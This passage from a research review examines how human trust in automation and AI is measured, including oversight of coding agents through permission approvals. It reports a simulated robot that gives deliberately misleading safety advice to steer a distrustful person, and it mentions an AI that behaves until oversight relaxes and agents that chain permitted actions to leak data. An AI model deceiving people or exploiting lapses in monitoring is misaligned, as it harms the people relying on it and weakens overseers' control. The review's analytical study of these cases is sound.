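The 15-point gain is probably an overestimate. Given the robot's success rates, even a supervisor who never interrupted would score only about 81 on average, while the interruption rates from the first experiment imply about 76 for the robot that never asked. The comparison was also narrow. The researchers calculated that, without an estimate of trust, trying a hard object was worth 1.02 points and asking was worth 1, so they designed the second robot never to ask. A robot that always asked for help with hard objects would have been a useful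 third option because it would avoid interruptions without estimating anyone's trust.

### Comparing the estimate with survey answers

In the first experiment, participants rated their trust in the robot from 0 to 10 each time it cleared a shelf. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted the model without these ratings, so they could use them to check whether its hidden state represented trust. They note that most researchers who fit such models to behaviour do not check this directly. The median probability of high trust rose with the ratings, and Mangalindan and colleagues concluded that the hidden state is "isomorphic" to self-reported trust, meaning that the two have the same structure.

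This is evidence that the estimate is related to trust, but "isomorphic" is too strong. On the curve the researchers fitted to the medians, ratings of 3, 5 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.46, 0.81 and 0.88. The estimate therefore hardly distinguishes people who feel neutral about the robot from those who trust it completely. Nobody gave a rating of 0, 1 or 2, so the low end of the curve is untested. Medians also hide differences between people, which were large for the middle ratings.

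The robot's record may explain some of the agreement between the estimate and people's ratings. The researchers' update formula counts an interruption as a bad experience, much like a failure, rather than applying Bayes' rule to it separately as we did in the warehouse example. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the robot's performance, and people's ratings presumably do too. Comparing the ratings with an estimate based only on the robot's successes and failures would show how much the supervisor's behaviour adds.

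### Different causes of the same choices

Trust is hard to infer from behaviour mainly because different mixtures of trust, self-confidence and workload can produce the same choices. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem. In Gao and Lee's model, for example, reliance depends on trust minus self-confidence, so an operator with a trust of 0.8 and a self-confidence of 0.6 will behave exactly like one with a trust of 0.5 and a self-confidence of 0.3.

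Workload can distort a model's estimate of trust in a similar way. Suppose our warehouse supervisor, whose estimated probability of high trust was 0.18, takes a long phone call and lets the robot pick up the next three objects, all successfully. The three successes alone would raise the estimate to 0.54. If the model also treats the supervisor's reliance as evidence of trust, the estimate rises to 0.88. The robot may then attempt something difficult just as the supervisor hangs up and starts paying attention again.

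A fitted trust state can be hard to interpret, as a study of trust repair shows. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) analysed the choices of 16 people who could either send a robot to deliver medicine in a simulated hospital or steer it themselves. When the robot failed, it gave a short explanation, gave a long explanation, apologised with a promise, or denied fault. In the fitted model, high trust stayed high with a probability of 0.88 after a denial and 0.67 after an apology. A long explanation was the most likely to restore low trust, with a probability of only 0.10.

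In the model, high trust also becomes low trust with a probability of 0.86 whenever someone chooses to steer, although they learn nothing new from steering about how the robot performs alone. The researchers interpret the choice as a lack of confidence in the robot. Habit would produce the same pattern, since people who steered last time may keep steering.

The points could also explain participants' choices. Participants gained 50 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 100 if it failed and gained 30 for steering it. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time, so sending it alone earned 12.5 points on average. Anyone who knew its true success rate and wanted the most points from deliveries would have steered every time. If steering had earned only 10 points, the same person would have sent the robot alone without thinking any better of it, and the model would probably have classified their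 trust as high. Mangalindan and colleagues report that their estimates matched participants' trust ratings, which is somewhat reassuring, but we cannot tell from the ratings how much the points contributed to each choice.

The causes of reliance can also differ from person to person. In Jeevanandam and Jain's 2025 model, drivers use the automation if their trust is high enough, their perceived risk is low enough or their workload is high enough. Among 16 drivers, changes in reliance depended on trust alone for six, on perceived risk alone for three, on both for two, and on trust and workload for one. For the other four, none of the three factors crossed its threshold. The model still predicted the behaviour of two of these four with 100 percent accuracy, because they never switched between automatic and manual driving. Accurate predictions alone therefore do not show that a model has measured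 trust.

A designer who only wants to predict interruptions may not care what the hidden state represents, as long as conditions stay the same. The meaning of that state matters more if the machine acts on its estimate. An explanation may help a supervisor who distrusts the robot, but it will waste the time of one who trusts it and prefers to do the job by hand.

### Ways to separate trust from other causes

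One remedy is to ask people for occasional ratings. Jeevanandam and Jain's 2026 study combined records of reliance with such ratings of trust, perceived risk and workload. Their method tracks the range of values each state could have, rather than a probability for each value. If a driver's reliance depends only on perceived risk, observing that reliance gives no information about their trust, so the possible range for trust generally widens until the next rating.

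They tested the method on the later part of each drive. For 11 drivers, at least 75 percent of the ratings were compatible with the estimated range. But a wide range is more likely to be compatible with any rating, and two of the four drivers with a perfect score had ranges that covered more than a third of all the possibilities. The method was better at predicting reliance. Given one moment when a driver was using the automation and another when they were not, it correctly identified which was which a minute in advance about 82 percent of the time on average, compared with 68 percent for a model that received no new data during that part of the drive.

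Trust ratings require interruptions that behavioural data avoid. Williams and colleagues suggest replacing regular surveys with event-triggered sampling, which collects a new rating only when an error exceeds a set threshold. This reduces interruptions, but ratings still depend on people's ability to judge their own trust.

Researchers can also vary one cause at a time, for example by giving the supervisor more work while keeping the robot the same. If the estimate of trust changes, the model is probably treating workload as trust. This takes time and participants, because testing two levels each of reliability, workload and difficulty of manual control requires eight conditions. But a model cannot learn the effect of something that never changes in its data. One driver in Jeevanandam and Jain's 2025 study gave the same workload rating throughout the first half of the drive. A model fitted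 to that half predicted reliance correctly only 41 percent of the time in the second half, when workload changed, although a model fitted to the whole drive was right 91 percent of the time. The automation in that study never failed, so researchers also cannot tell from the data how these drivers' trust would respond to a failure.

A third remedy is to include self-confidence and workload in the model as separate hidden states. This quickly increases the amount of data needed. With a single high-or-low state, we have to estimate two probabilities for each kind of experience. With two such states that can affect each other, we have to estimate 12, and with three, 56. Mangalindan and colleagues say this need for data is one reason most models of this type have only a high and a low level of trust.

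Jeevanandam and Jain's 2025 model needs only 12 numbers per driver, partly because it makes two simplifying assumptions. It assumes that trust, risk and workload do not affect each other, and that they change in the same way whether or not the driver is using the automation. The second assumption conflicts with Lee and See's feedback loop, in which people learn about a system by relying on it.

Adding extra states to a model is useful only if the data include a measure besides reliance that changes with them. Akash and colleagues' 2020 model of trust and workload uses response times as well as compliance, and a 2023 model of trust and self-confidence by Williams, Yuh and Jain uses ratings and task performance. If the data record only reliance, adding self-confidence to the model just provides another way to explain the same choices.

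## Cooperation and reduced checking as measures of trust

Hidden-state models estimate trust from whether people leave a task to a machine or take it back. Some economists and game theorists instead infer trust from cooperation with a partner who could exploit that cooperation, and others from how rarely people check what the partner has done.

### The Trust Game

Economists often measure trust with the Trust Game, in which an investor receives some money and chooses how much of it to send to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the trustee chooses how much to send back. Suppose the investor has $10 and sends $6, which the experimenter triples to $18. If the trustee returns half, the investor ends up with $4 + $9 = $13 and the trustee with $9. Both have done better than if the investor had sent nothing, but the trustee could have kept all $18 and left the investor with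 $4.

Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust. An investor who cares only about money should send some only if they expect to get back more than a third of the tripled amount, so sending $6 suggests a fairly good opinion of the trustee. But investors may also send money out of generosity or because they enjoy a gamble, and one who thinks well of the trustee may send nothing because they can't afford to lose $6.

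Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, make the more basic objection that sending money is a cooperative act, so researchers who call it trust have equated trust with one of its effects. The Trust Game can't test the common assumption that trust promotes cooperation, because investors who cooperate more are more trusting by definition. Testing it requires a measure of trust that can change while cooperation stays the same.

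### Trust as reduced monitoring

Perret and colleagues propose measuring trust by how far someone reduces their monitoring of a partner who has behaved well. They draw on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that trust saves people from working out everything that could go wrong. For example, two shopkeepers may both pay a supplier promptly, but one still counts every delivery while the other has stopped. They cooperate equally, but by this measure only the second trusts the supplier.

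A researcher can apply this measure just by observing whether someone checks. It requires no questionnaire or access to internal states, so it works for AI agents as well as people.

In Perret and colleagues' model, two players meet for many rounds and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Finding out whether the partner really cooperated has a cost, just as a buyer may have to examine goods closely to tell whether they are genuine. A well-known strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move, so it has to pay this cost every round. The trust-based strategy is cheaper:

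1. Play tit-for-tat and check the partner every round.
2. Keep count of how many more times the partner has cooperated than defected.
3. Once this number reaches a threshold, cooperate in every round but check only with probability p.
4. If a check reveals a defection, go back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

Other players always cooperate, always defect, or exploit trust by cooperating until the threshold and then defecting. Perret and colleagues modelled populations of 100 players who tend to copy whoever earns more. In the main analysis, games lasted 50 rounds on average, the threshold was 3 and p was 0.25. They then compared how often players cooperated with and without the two strategies that depend on the threshold, in three kinds of game:

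| Game | Best move if the partner cooperates | Best move if the partner defects | Effect of adding the threshold strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defect | Defect | More cooperation |
| Snowdrift | Defect | Cooperate | Little effect |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect | Little effect |

Trust promotes cooperation most when the temptation to defect is high. In the Stag Hunt, nobody gains by defecting against a cooperative partner, so once cooperation is common, players who always cooperate do well and lose no payoff to checking. Many players still use the trust-based strategy, but it adds little to cooperation.

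These results change if players sometimes defect by mistake. Between two tit-for-tat players, one mistake starts a series of retaliations. A trusting player who checks a quarter of the time misses three out of four mistakes and keeps cooperating. With a moderate rate of mistakes, trust therefore promotes cooperation even in the Stag Hunt. When Perret and colleagues increased trust further by lowering p from 0.25 to 0.04, cooperation rose in the Snowdrift and Stag Hunt games but fell in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

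Perret and colleagues suggest that experimenters could measure trust by how often people choose to pay for a check. A simple count of checks would misclassify the players in their model who always defect, because they never check but don't trust their partners either. A fall in checking is evidence of trust only if it follows good experience and the person still has something to lose if the partner defects.

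### Users and AI developers

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply this idea to people who use AI systems and the companies that develop them. Each developer offers either a safe system, which costs more to build, or an unsafe one, which brings a penalty. Users choose among five strategies:

| Strategy | What the user does |
|---|---|
| Always adopt | Uses the system every round and never checks it |
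| Never adopt | Never uses the system |
| Tit-for-tat | Uses the system at first and checks every round, then keeps using it only while it is safe |
| Trust-based | Plays tit-for-tat until the system has been safe for several rounds in a row, then keeps using it and checks only occasionally |
| Distrust-based | Plays tit-for-tat until the system has been unsafe for several rounds in a row, then stops using it and checks only occasionally |

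Users copy more successful users, and developers copy more successful developers. Bashir and colleagues highlight three outcomes that can last:

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers offer unsafe systems and nobody uses them | Unsafe systems do users more harm than good |
| Developers offer unsafe systems and everyone uses them | Unsafe systems still do users more good than harm, and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety |
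| Developers offer safe systems and everyone uses them | The penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety |

The first and third outcomes can be stable under the same conditions. If unsafe systems are harmful and penalties are high, users may end up with safe systems or with none, depending on how many users and developers choose each strategy at the start.

Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely adopted systems require both sufficient penalties and users who are able to check at least occasionally. However, their stability condition includes only the penalties. In the stable safe outcome, users adopt without checking because the penalty alone is enough to keep developers building safe systems.

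Low checking costs matter more when penalties are low. In one set of simulations, safety cost an extra 0.5 per round, the penalty was only 0.1, and a safe system was worth 4 to the user. When checks cost little, developers soon offered safe systems. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, most users stopped checking, developers took advantage of this, and users eventually abandoned the systems.

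We can calculate how much checking is enough from the payoffs in these simulations. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round from each user. An unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, but only 0.39 from users who check, because they leave after the first round. If everyone starts out willing to use the system, unsafe development earns more only when over about 89 percent of users never check. Checking by about 11 percent of users is therefore enough to protect everyone, but each of them could save money by stopping. If enough of them stop, unsafe development becomes more profitable again, which helps explain the cycles.

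A low rate of checking doesn't show whether users' trust is well placed, because hardly anyone checks in either of the two outcomes with widespread adoption, and the systems are safe in only one of them.

### What less checking saves and risks

For a trusting user with a safe developer, Bashir and colleagues' payoffs give this average cost:

average checking cost per round = (threshold × cost of a check + (rounds − threshold) × p × cost of a check) ÷ rounds

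Suppose the game lasts 50 rounds, the threshold is 5, p is 0.2 and each check costs 0.1. The first five rounds cost 0.5 in total, and the other 45 cost 45 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.9 on average. The average cost per round is therefore 1.4 ÷ 50 = 0.028, compared with 0.1 for a user who always checks.

However, if the partner turns bad after the fifth round, the user will take about five rounds on average to notice. There is a 33 percent chance that they will still not have noticed after five bad rounds, and an 11 percent chance after ten. Other values of p give a different balance:

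| Chance of a check after the threshold | Average cost per round with a good partner | Average number of bad rounds if the partner turns bad after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.028 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 0.014 | 21 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 45 |

Whether p = 0.2 is a good choice depends on how common bad partners are and how much harm they do. Compared with constant checking, p = 0.2 saves 3.6 over the whole game with a good partner and allows four extra bad rounds with a bad one. If one partner in ten turns bad after round 5, and users leave as soon as they notice, constant checking is better only if a bad round reduces the user's payoff by more than about 8, or 80 times as much as a check does. Harm that large is plausible for an AI agent that could delete a company's database, but not for one that suggests recipes.

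Bashir and colleagues' model leaves out this risk because its developers are either safe or unsafe from the start. A user with the trust-based strategy catches an unsafe developer in the first round, so never reaches the stage of occasional checks. The partner who turns bad comes from Perret and colleagues' model, and they compare it to an AI system that seems to share its developers' goals until the developers relax their oversight.

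### Whether people check less as trust grows

The models show when checking less would be advantageous, but not whether people then check less. Perret and colleagues cite a Trust Game experiment by Goeschl and Jarke in which investors had to pay to learn what the trustee had done. Investors checked less when checks cost money, and less in later rounds. The decline over rounds resembles the trust-based strategy, but information about a partner is also less useful near the end of a game, when few decisions remain.

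Researchers can compare people's ratings of trust in automation with how often they look at what it is doing. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who reported more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Muir and Moray had similarly found that operators monitored automation less when they trusted it more. Trust in the automation's process or purpose had no such relationship with looking, possibly because a glance at a display shows whether the automation is doing its job but little about how it works or why its designers built it. If so, reduced looking measures only trust in performance, one of Lee and See's three bases of trust.

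Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people respond to chatbots in everyday use. They used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies to chatbot answers. Of these, 368,644 responded to a claim or recommendation that the user could have checked. In 28.7 percent of those 368,644 replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging").

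Users questioned answers at a roughly flat rate throughout a conversation, although the rate should fall if people follow the trust-based strategy within a conversation. They questioned 21.9 percent of answers after questioning the previous one, compared with 8.2 percent after accepting it. But about four-fifths of this difference remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so most of it reflects differences between conversations rather than a reaction to the previous answer.

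This is only weak evidence against the strategy. People may reach their threshold over months of use and bring their trust to each new conversation. Satisfied users may also leave early. Biswas and Lin stress that accepting an answer does not reveal private trust, because the user may have checked the answer elsewhere. Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" checks its answer only with the chatbot itself.

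### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI coding agents provide more direct data on monitoring because many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, but those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

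Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust", and it is roughly what the threshold strategy would predict. But trust may not be the only cause. Over three months, the longest stretches that Claude Code worked without stopping also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests that trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed to that trend. The tasks and improvements could also have made users more willing to approve actions automatically. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the start.

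Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked. However, a user who sees every action beforehand can reject a bad one, while a user who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt. The higher rate therefore doesn't prove that experienced users watch the agent more closely.

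Users can also check an agent's work after it has finished. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real coding sessions, reports that users interrupted Claude Code in only 3.5 to 5.2 percent of turns, but interrupted it or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. A researcher who counted only interruptions would conclude that these users hardly monitored the agent.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about how they review an agent's code and approve its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions this way more often than developers who did not know of any. Knowing about incidents probably did not make them trust agents more.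 Perhaps people who use agents heavily both hear of more incidents and have more requests to approve.

The approval rate is an even less reliable measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes. A user who approves a harmless command after reading it carefully has still monitored the agent, and one who rejects a plan may have changed their mind about what they want. How long people spend reading a request, or whether they notice a bad one, would be a better measure of their monitoring.

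### Fatigue, cost and inability

Anthropic tested whether people notice bad requests by having a research vendor insert one dangerous command into the permission requests that 1,053 paid testers saw. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic used these results to argue for its automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

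The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with both fatigue and the trust-based strategy, since fifty harmless requests are tiring to read but also evidence that the next one will be harmless. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving testers a break. If fatigue caused the fall, testers should catch more dangerous commands after the break, but trust based on a good record should change little.

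Neither explanation accounts for the low rate early in a session, before much fatigue or trust could build up. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a dangerous command. In a real workplace, people have more at stake but also more reasons to hurry. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. The practitioners' scrutiny of agents depended on time pressure and the task's importance as well as on trust. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because such approvals may reflect fatigue.

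Even when people are alert, reduced checking can be a misleading measure of trust, because how much they check depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a lawyer uses an AI system to draft letters. Checking a letter's citations takes two minutes, and a wrong citation takes an hour to fix later. If checks always find errors, it is worth checking any letter with more than a 2 in 60 chance of containing one, or about 3 percent. The firm then cancels its subscription to a legal database, and a check takes 20 minutes, so it is worth checking only if the chance of an error is above 33 percent. A lawyer who thinks that a quarter of the letters contain errors would check every letter before the change and none after it. By the monitoring measure, the lawyer's trust would have risen sharply, although their opinion of the system is the same.

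Users of AI agents may also check less for reasons other than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with users' review of agents' actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. Some had turned off permission requests and accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. These users may trust the agent no more than someone who answers every request.

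Others cannot check in any useful way. In an example from the same paper, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. According to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent might ask to read a customer list and later ask to post a message on a public website. Each request could be harmless alone, but together they could leak the list. In Biswas and Lin's data, about 32 percent of checkable answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.3 percent contained a web address. The records may leave out sources that users saw on screen, but many users probably had no quick way to check what the chatbot told them.

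If a check would reveal nothing, people who distrust a system have no more reason to check it than people who trust it, so not checking isn't evidence of trust, just as relying on a system isn't evidence of trust when people can't refuse to. Someone who strongly distrusts an agent but can't evaluate its commands can act on that distrust only by no longer using it, so we should look at whether they keep using it when they have an alternative.

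Reduced checking is better evidence of trust when checks are easy and informative. Perret and colleagues suggest experiments in which people can pay to verify an AI system's advice. Researchers could vary the price to find out when each person stops checking. If our lawyer could check a letter's citations in ten seconds, skipping the check would be worthwhile only if fewer than about one letter in 360 contained an error. A lawyer who still didn't check would either have a very high opinion of the system or not have thought about the risk, and we would have to ask them to find out which.

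## Whether trust should be a means of influencing behaviour

A lawyer who stops checking an AI system's citations gets through more letters, so the company that sells the system has a commercial reason to win the lawyer's trust. Suppose it gives the system a friendlier tone for that purpose. An experiment could show whether the tone makes lawyers trust the system more and check it less, but not whether the company ought to use the tone this way, which is a normative question. If the system invents citations, a tone that succeeds in reducing checks leaves lawyers worse off.

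### Does raising trust change behaviour?

The factual claim is that something the designer does raises people's trust, and that higher trust then changes what they do. When researchers make automation more reliable, trust and dependence usually rise together, which gives both parts of the claim some support. But better automation can also change behaviour by means other than trust, and many attempts to raise trust change something easier, such as tone or wording, instead of reliability.

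*Personalized to Persuade* tested tone and personal references on 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about Harborview, a fictional city at risk of flooding, where experts recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, which would leave less for other public services. They approved or rejected the budget, talked to an AI assistant that gave all of them the same arguments against the experts' recommendation, and then decided again. For some participants, the assistant was warm and used greetings, praise and emojis. For others, it related its arguments to their job, studies or hobbies. The rest had an assistant with both features or neither.

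In every group, 38 to 44 percent of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it, or 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved it. Participants noticed the assistant's warmth and personal references, but neither had a detectable effect on their trust or decisions. Used alone, each feature made the assistant less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts.

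The researchers also looked for an indirect effect, in which a feature raises trust and trust then changes the decision. They found none. An indirect effect is a product:

indirect effect = effect of the feature on trust × effect of trust on the decision

If warmth raised trust by half a point, and each point of trust made people 6 percentage points more likely to switch, the indirect effect would be the product of the two, or 3 percentage points. In this experiment, warmth and personal references hardly changed trust, so the product had to be close to zero however strongly trust affects decisions. The result is evidence that these features do little to raise trust, but not that trust has little influence on behaviour.

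Trust in the assistant's competence predicted switching, but the researchers measured it after the decision, when participants who had switched may have wanted to think well of the assistant. Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted its competence less but relied on it more.

Trust may also have had little to do with the high rate of switching. The assistant gave participants reasons to reject the budget, and the same reasons might have persuaded them in a leaflet. The experts spoke first and had no chance to reply, so the experiment doesn't establish the paper's suggestion that people defer to AI more than to experts.

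Labelling a system is an even easier way to try to raise trust in it. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people a definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". Participants then read three short scenarios about an AI system that helped a driver with planning, parking or steering. The two groups' scenarios differed only in whether they used the word "trustworthy" or "reliable".

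The choice of word did not significantly affect how much participants blamed the system, how confident they would be driving with it or whether they intended to use it. It also did not affect ratings of the technology's competence or answers to a general question about trust. The word "trustworthy" raised only two of eight ratings, those for how easy the technology would be to learn and whether it cares about people's well-being.

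The result for ease of learning could easily be chance. It was just significant, and eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one false positive. The result for well-being was much stronger, but the definition of trustworthy AI had mentioned caring about ethical norms, so participants may have repeated what they had read. The study also measured intentions rather than behaviour, and its estimate for intention to use was imprecise. The odds of a higher rating with "trustworthy" could plausibly have been anywhere from a third lower to a quarter higher than with "reliable".

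People may also take advice from a system they say they distrust. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. So far, improving a system's performance looks like a more dependable way to raise trust than giving it a friendly tone or a label, and a system can sometimes influence people without their trust.

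### Trust as a way to get useful systems used

Everett and colleagues observe that many computer scientists want people to trust AI so that they will adopt it. Policymakers have made the same argument about health care. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) oppose this argument in *Before and beyond trust*. They quote a 2019 article in *The Lancet* that blamed a "deficit of trust" for holding back collaborations such as the one between Google Health and Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

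This argument deserves serious attention because people miss correct answers when they ignore a good system. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports 1,384 cases in which a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI system was right. The dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 139 of them. In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the system was wrong, and the dermatologists gave up the right answer in 82. The advice therefore led to a net gain of 57 correct answers, whereas adopting the system's answer in all of these cases would have gained 1,384 − 569 = 815.

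The researchers conclude that professionals need to be convinced of the value of such systems. But these dermatologists' trust was only weakly related to how far they moved towards the advice, so raising it might recover few of the lost correct answers. It could also make them accept more of the wrong advice. A method that raises trust without giving people evidence, such as a warm tone, would raise it just as much for a system whose advice was worse than the dermatologists' own judgement.

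Supporters could reply that we should promote trust only in systems that have proved useful. That restriction is sensible, but supporters would then need to measure how often people follow the system when it is right and when it is wrong, as well as how often they use it.

### A robot that benefits from distrust

Making behaviour the only target can have stranger results. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a robot and a person searching 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans for danger and recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is heavy and slows them down. The robot's planning software takes the person's trust into account and chooses the recommendation that should give the team the best score over the rest of the mission.

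The software needs an assumption about what people do when they don't follow the robot. Under the "disuse" assumption, they use their own judgement. Under the "reverse psychology" assumption, they do the opposite of what the robot recommends. The team's losses at each site, in points for injury and lost time, are the same in both cases:

| | Wears the gear | Goes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 61 | 110 |
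| No threat | 50 | 6 |

Suppose the robot estimates a 90 percent chance of a threat. The average loss is 59.9 points with the gear and 99.6 without it, so the person should wear it. But suppose the person's trust is only 0.2, which in this model means that they follow the robot 20 percent of the time and otherwise do the opposite. The expected losses are then:

robot recommends the gear: 0.2 × 59.9 + 0.8 × 99.6 = 91.7

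robot recommends going without it: 0.8 × 59.9 + 0.2 × 99.6 = 67.8

The software therefore recommends going without the gear. When the person finds a threat, the recommendation proves wrong, which lowers trust further and makes the person even more likely to do the opposite next time. A trust of 0.1 is about as useful for steering the person as a trust of 0.9. Failures change trust more than successes do, so if trust starts near the middle, the quickest way to make the person predictable is to lose their trust.

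Guo and colleagues ran each version of the mission 10,000 times. When the robot's sensing was accurate and people behaved as the reverse-psychology model assumes, the team lost an average of 798 points if trust started at 0.67 and 768 if it started at 0.33. In the second case, trust had fallen to 0.22 by the end. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the team with less trust worked slightly better.

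That success depended on whether the assumption was correct. When people with an initial trust of 0.33 actually used their own judgement, software that assumed reverse psychology lost 809 points, while software that assumed correctly lost 711.

Guo and colleagues' remedy was a bonus for recommendations that raise trust, which was largest at the first few sites. With the bonus, the team earned only 3 fewer points if trust started at 0.67, but 65 fewer if it started at 0.33, because the robot had to gain people's trust before it could guide them well. At the last site, where the bonus was almost zero, misleading recommendations could still be the best choice.

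This remedy worked partly because the simulation counted a recommendation as raising trust only if it matched whether a threat was present, so the bonus for trust rewarded accuracy. If flattery had also raised trust, the bonus could have rewarded flattery.

The simulation involved no people, and Guo and colleagues' evidence for reverse psychology comes from relationships between humans. Under the disuse assumption, the robot did not give misleading recommendations, because it had better information than the person and could help only if the person listened. The problem is therefore not inevitable, but it shows that a designer who considers only what people do, and not whether the advice they receive is honest, may have no reason to prefer trust to distrust.

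### Matching trust to trustworthiness

Lee and See also treat trust as a means of influencing behaviour, but their goal is appropriate reliance rather than as much use as possible. Designers therefore have to lower trust in a poor system as well as raise it in a good one.

The approach needs a further condition, because a designer could match trust to trustworthiness by deceiving users. Suppose drivers trust a lane-keeping system too much, and the manufacturer adds random false warnings until their trust falls to a suitable level. The drivers may supervise the system better, but they now have false beliefs about where it fails. They may watch it closely on straight roads, where it works well, and relax on sharp bends, where it doesn't.

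*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025) reports a condition that would rule this out. An international panel of experts agreed that people should promote only "warranted" trust in medical AI, meaning trust that is justified, plausible and well grounded. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that a system's objective capabilities should be the reason people rely on it. The manufacturer could meet this condition by showing drivers how the system performs on different kinds of road.

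But evidence doesn't always lead to trust. Everett and colleagues stress that people infer trustworthiness from limited cues, and that studies disagree about whether making an AI system easier to interpret increases trust in it. People may therefore still trust a system too little even when its designer provides honest evidence. Under the stricter version of this approach, the designer should then look for clearer evidence rather than rely on charm.

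To test whether the approach has worked, researchers need to measure reliance when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### Supporting a process of trusting

Matching trust to trustworthiness works best when a person supervises a machine that has a well-defined task. Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that this approach is too narrow for complex work, where people must make difficult decisions with incomplete information. Giving them more information may not help, because it can tire them until they leave decisions to the machine and stop feeling responsible for them.

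Chiou and Lee favour a "relational" view, which studies the person and the machine as a pair that affect each other. On this view, designers should support a continuing process in which people can test the machine, correct it and revise their trust as it responds, rather than aim for maximum trust or one correct level of it. Responsivity, their term for the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, makes this process possible.

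Suppose our baggage-screening aid keeps drawing boxes around laptop chargers. Calibration would teach the screener to trust those boxes less. A more responsive aid would let the screener mark the boxes as mistakes and would draw fewer of them afterwards. The screener's trust might end up at the same level in both cases, but the screener can improve the aid only in the second.

Chiou and Lee propose five criteria for responsivity:

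- **Ability:** the machine has the resources for its task and tells people in time when it doesn't.
- **Human-centred design:** it anticipates people's needs and notices when they miss something important.
- **Collaboration:** it is clear who does what, and the machine takes the initiative when appropriate.
- **Contextualisation:** the machine takes account of changes in its surroundings, including feedback from people.
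- **Prioritisation:** it puts shared goals first, even if they conflict with the goals of the person using it.

Chiou and Lee acknowledge the criticism that the relational view is not yet specific enough to test. They are turning these criteria into a rating scale, which they plan to try out on people. Their review of existing studies found substantial support for each criterion and no gaps in the list. However, the one search they quote combined a quality such as "adaptability" with words for trust and machines. Such searches are good at finding support for qualities already on the list but may miss others.

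A harder problem is that an aid can meet the last criterion without helping with the person's own goals, which are what trust concerns in Lee and See's definition. Suppose the screener wants to clear the queue before a break, but the aid slows the belt because the airport wants more careful searches. The screener may correctly conclude that the aid will not help with their own goal. The relational view at least lets us identify this conflict, whereas a single trust rating would show only that the screener had become less trusting. But the relational view doesn't settle whose goals should prevail, or what the screener should be able to do about the conflict.

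To test this approach, researchers would need to record what the screener objected to, whether the aid changed in response, and how the screener's trust and reliance changed afterwards. A compliance rate alone could be misleading, since a screener who often overrules a responsive aid may be teaching it.

### Regulation first, trust as a result

The aid's manufacturer and the airport have more power over the aid than the screener does, and patients have even less power over the systems that hospitals use. Kerasidou and colleagues therefore argue that institutions should make AI safe to rely on before anyone tries to make people trust it.

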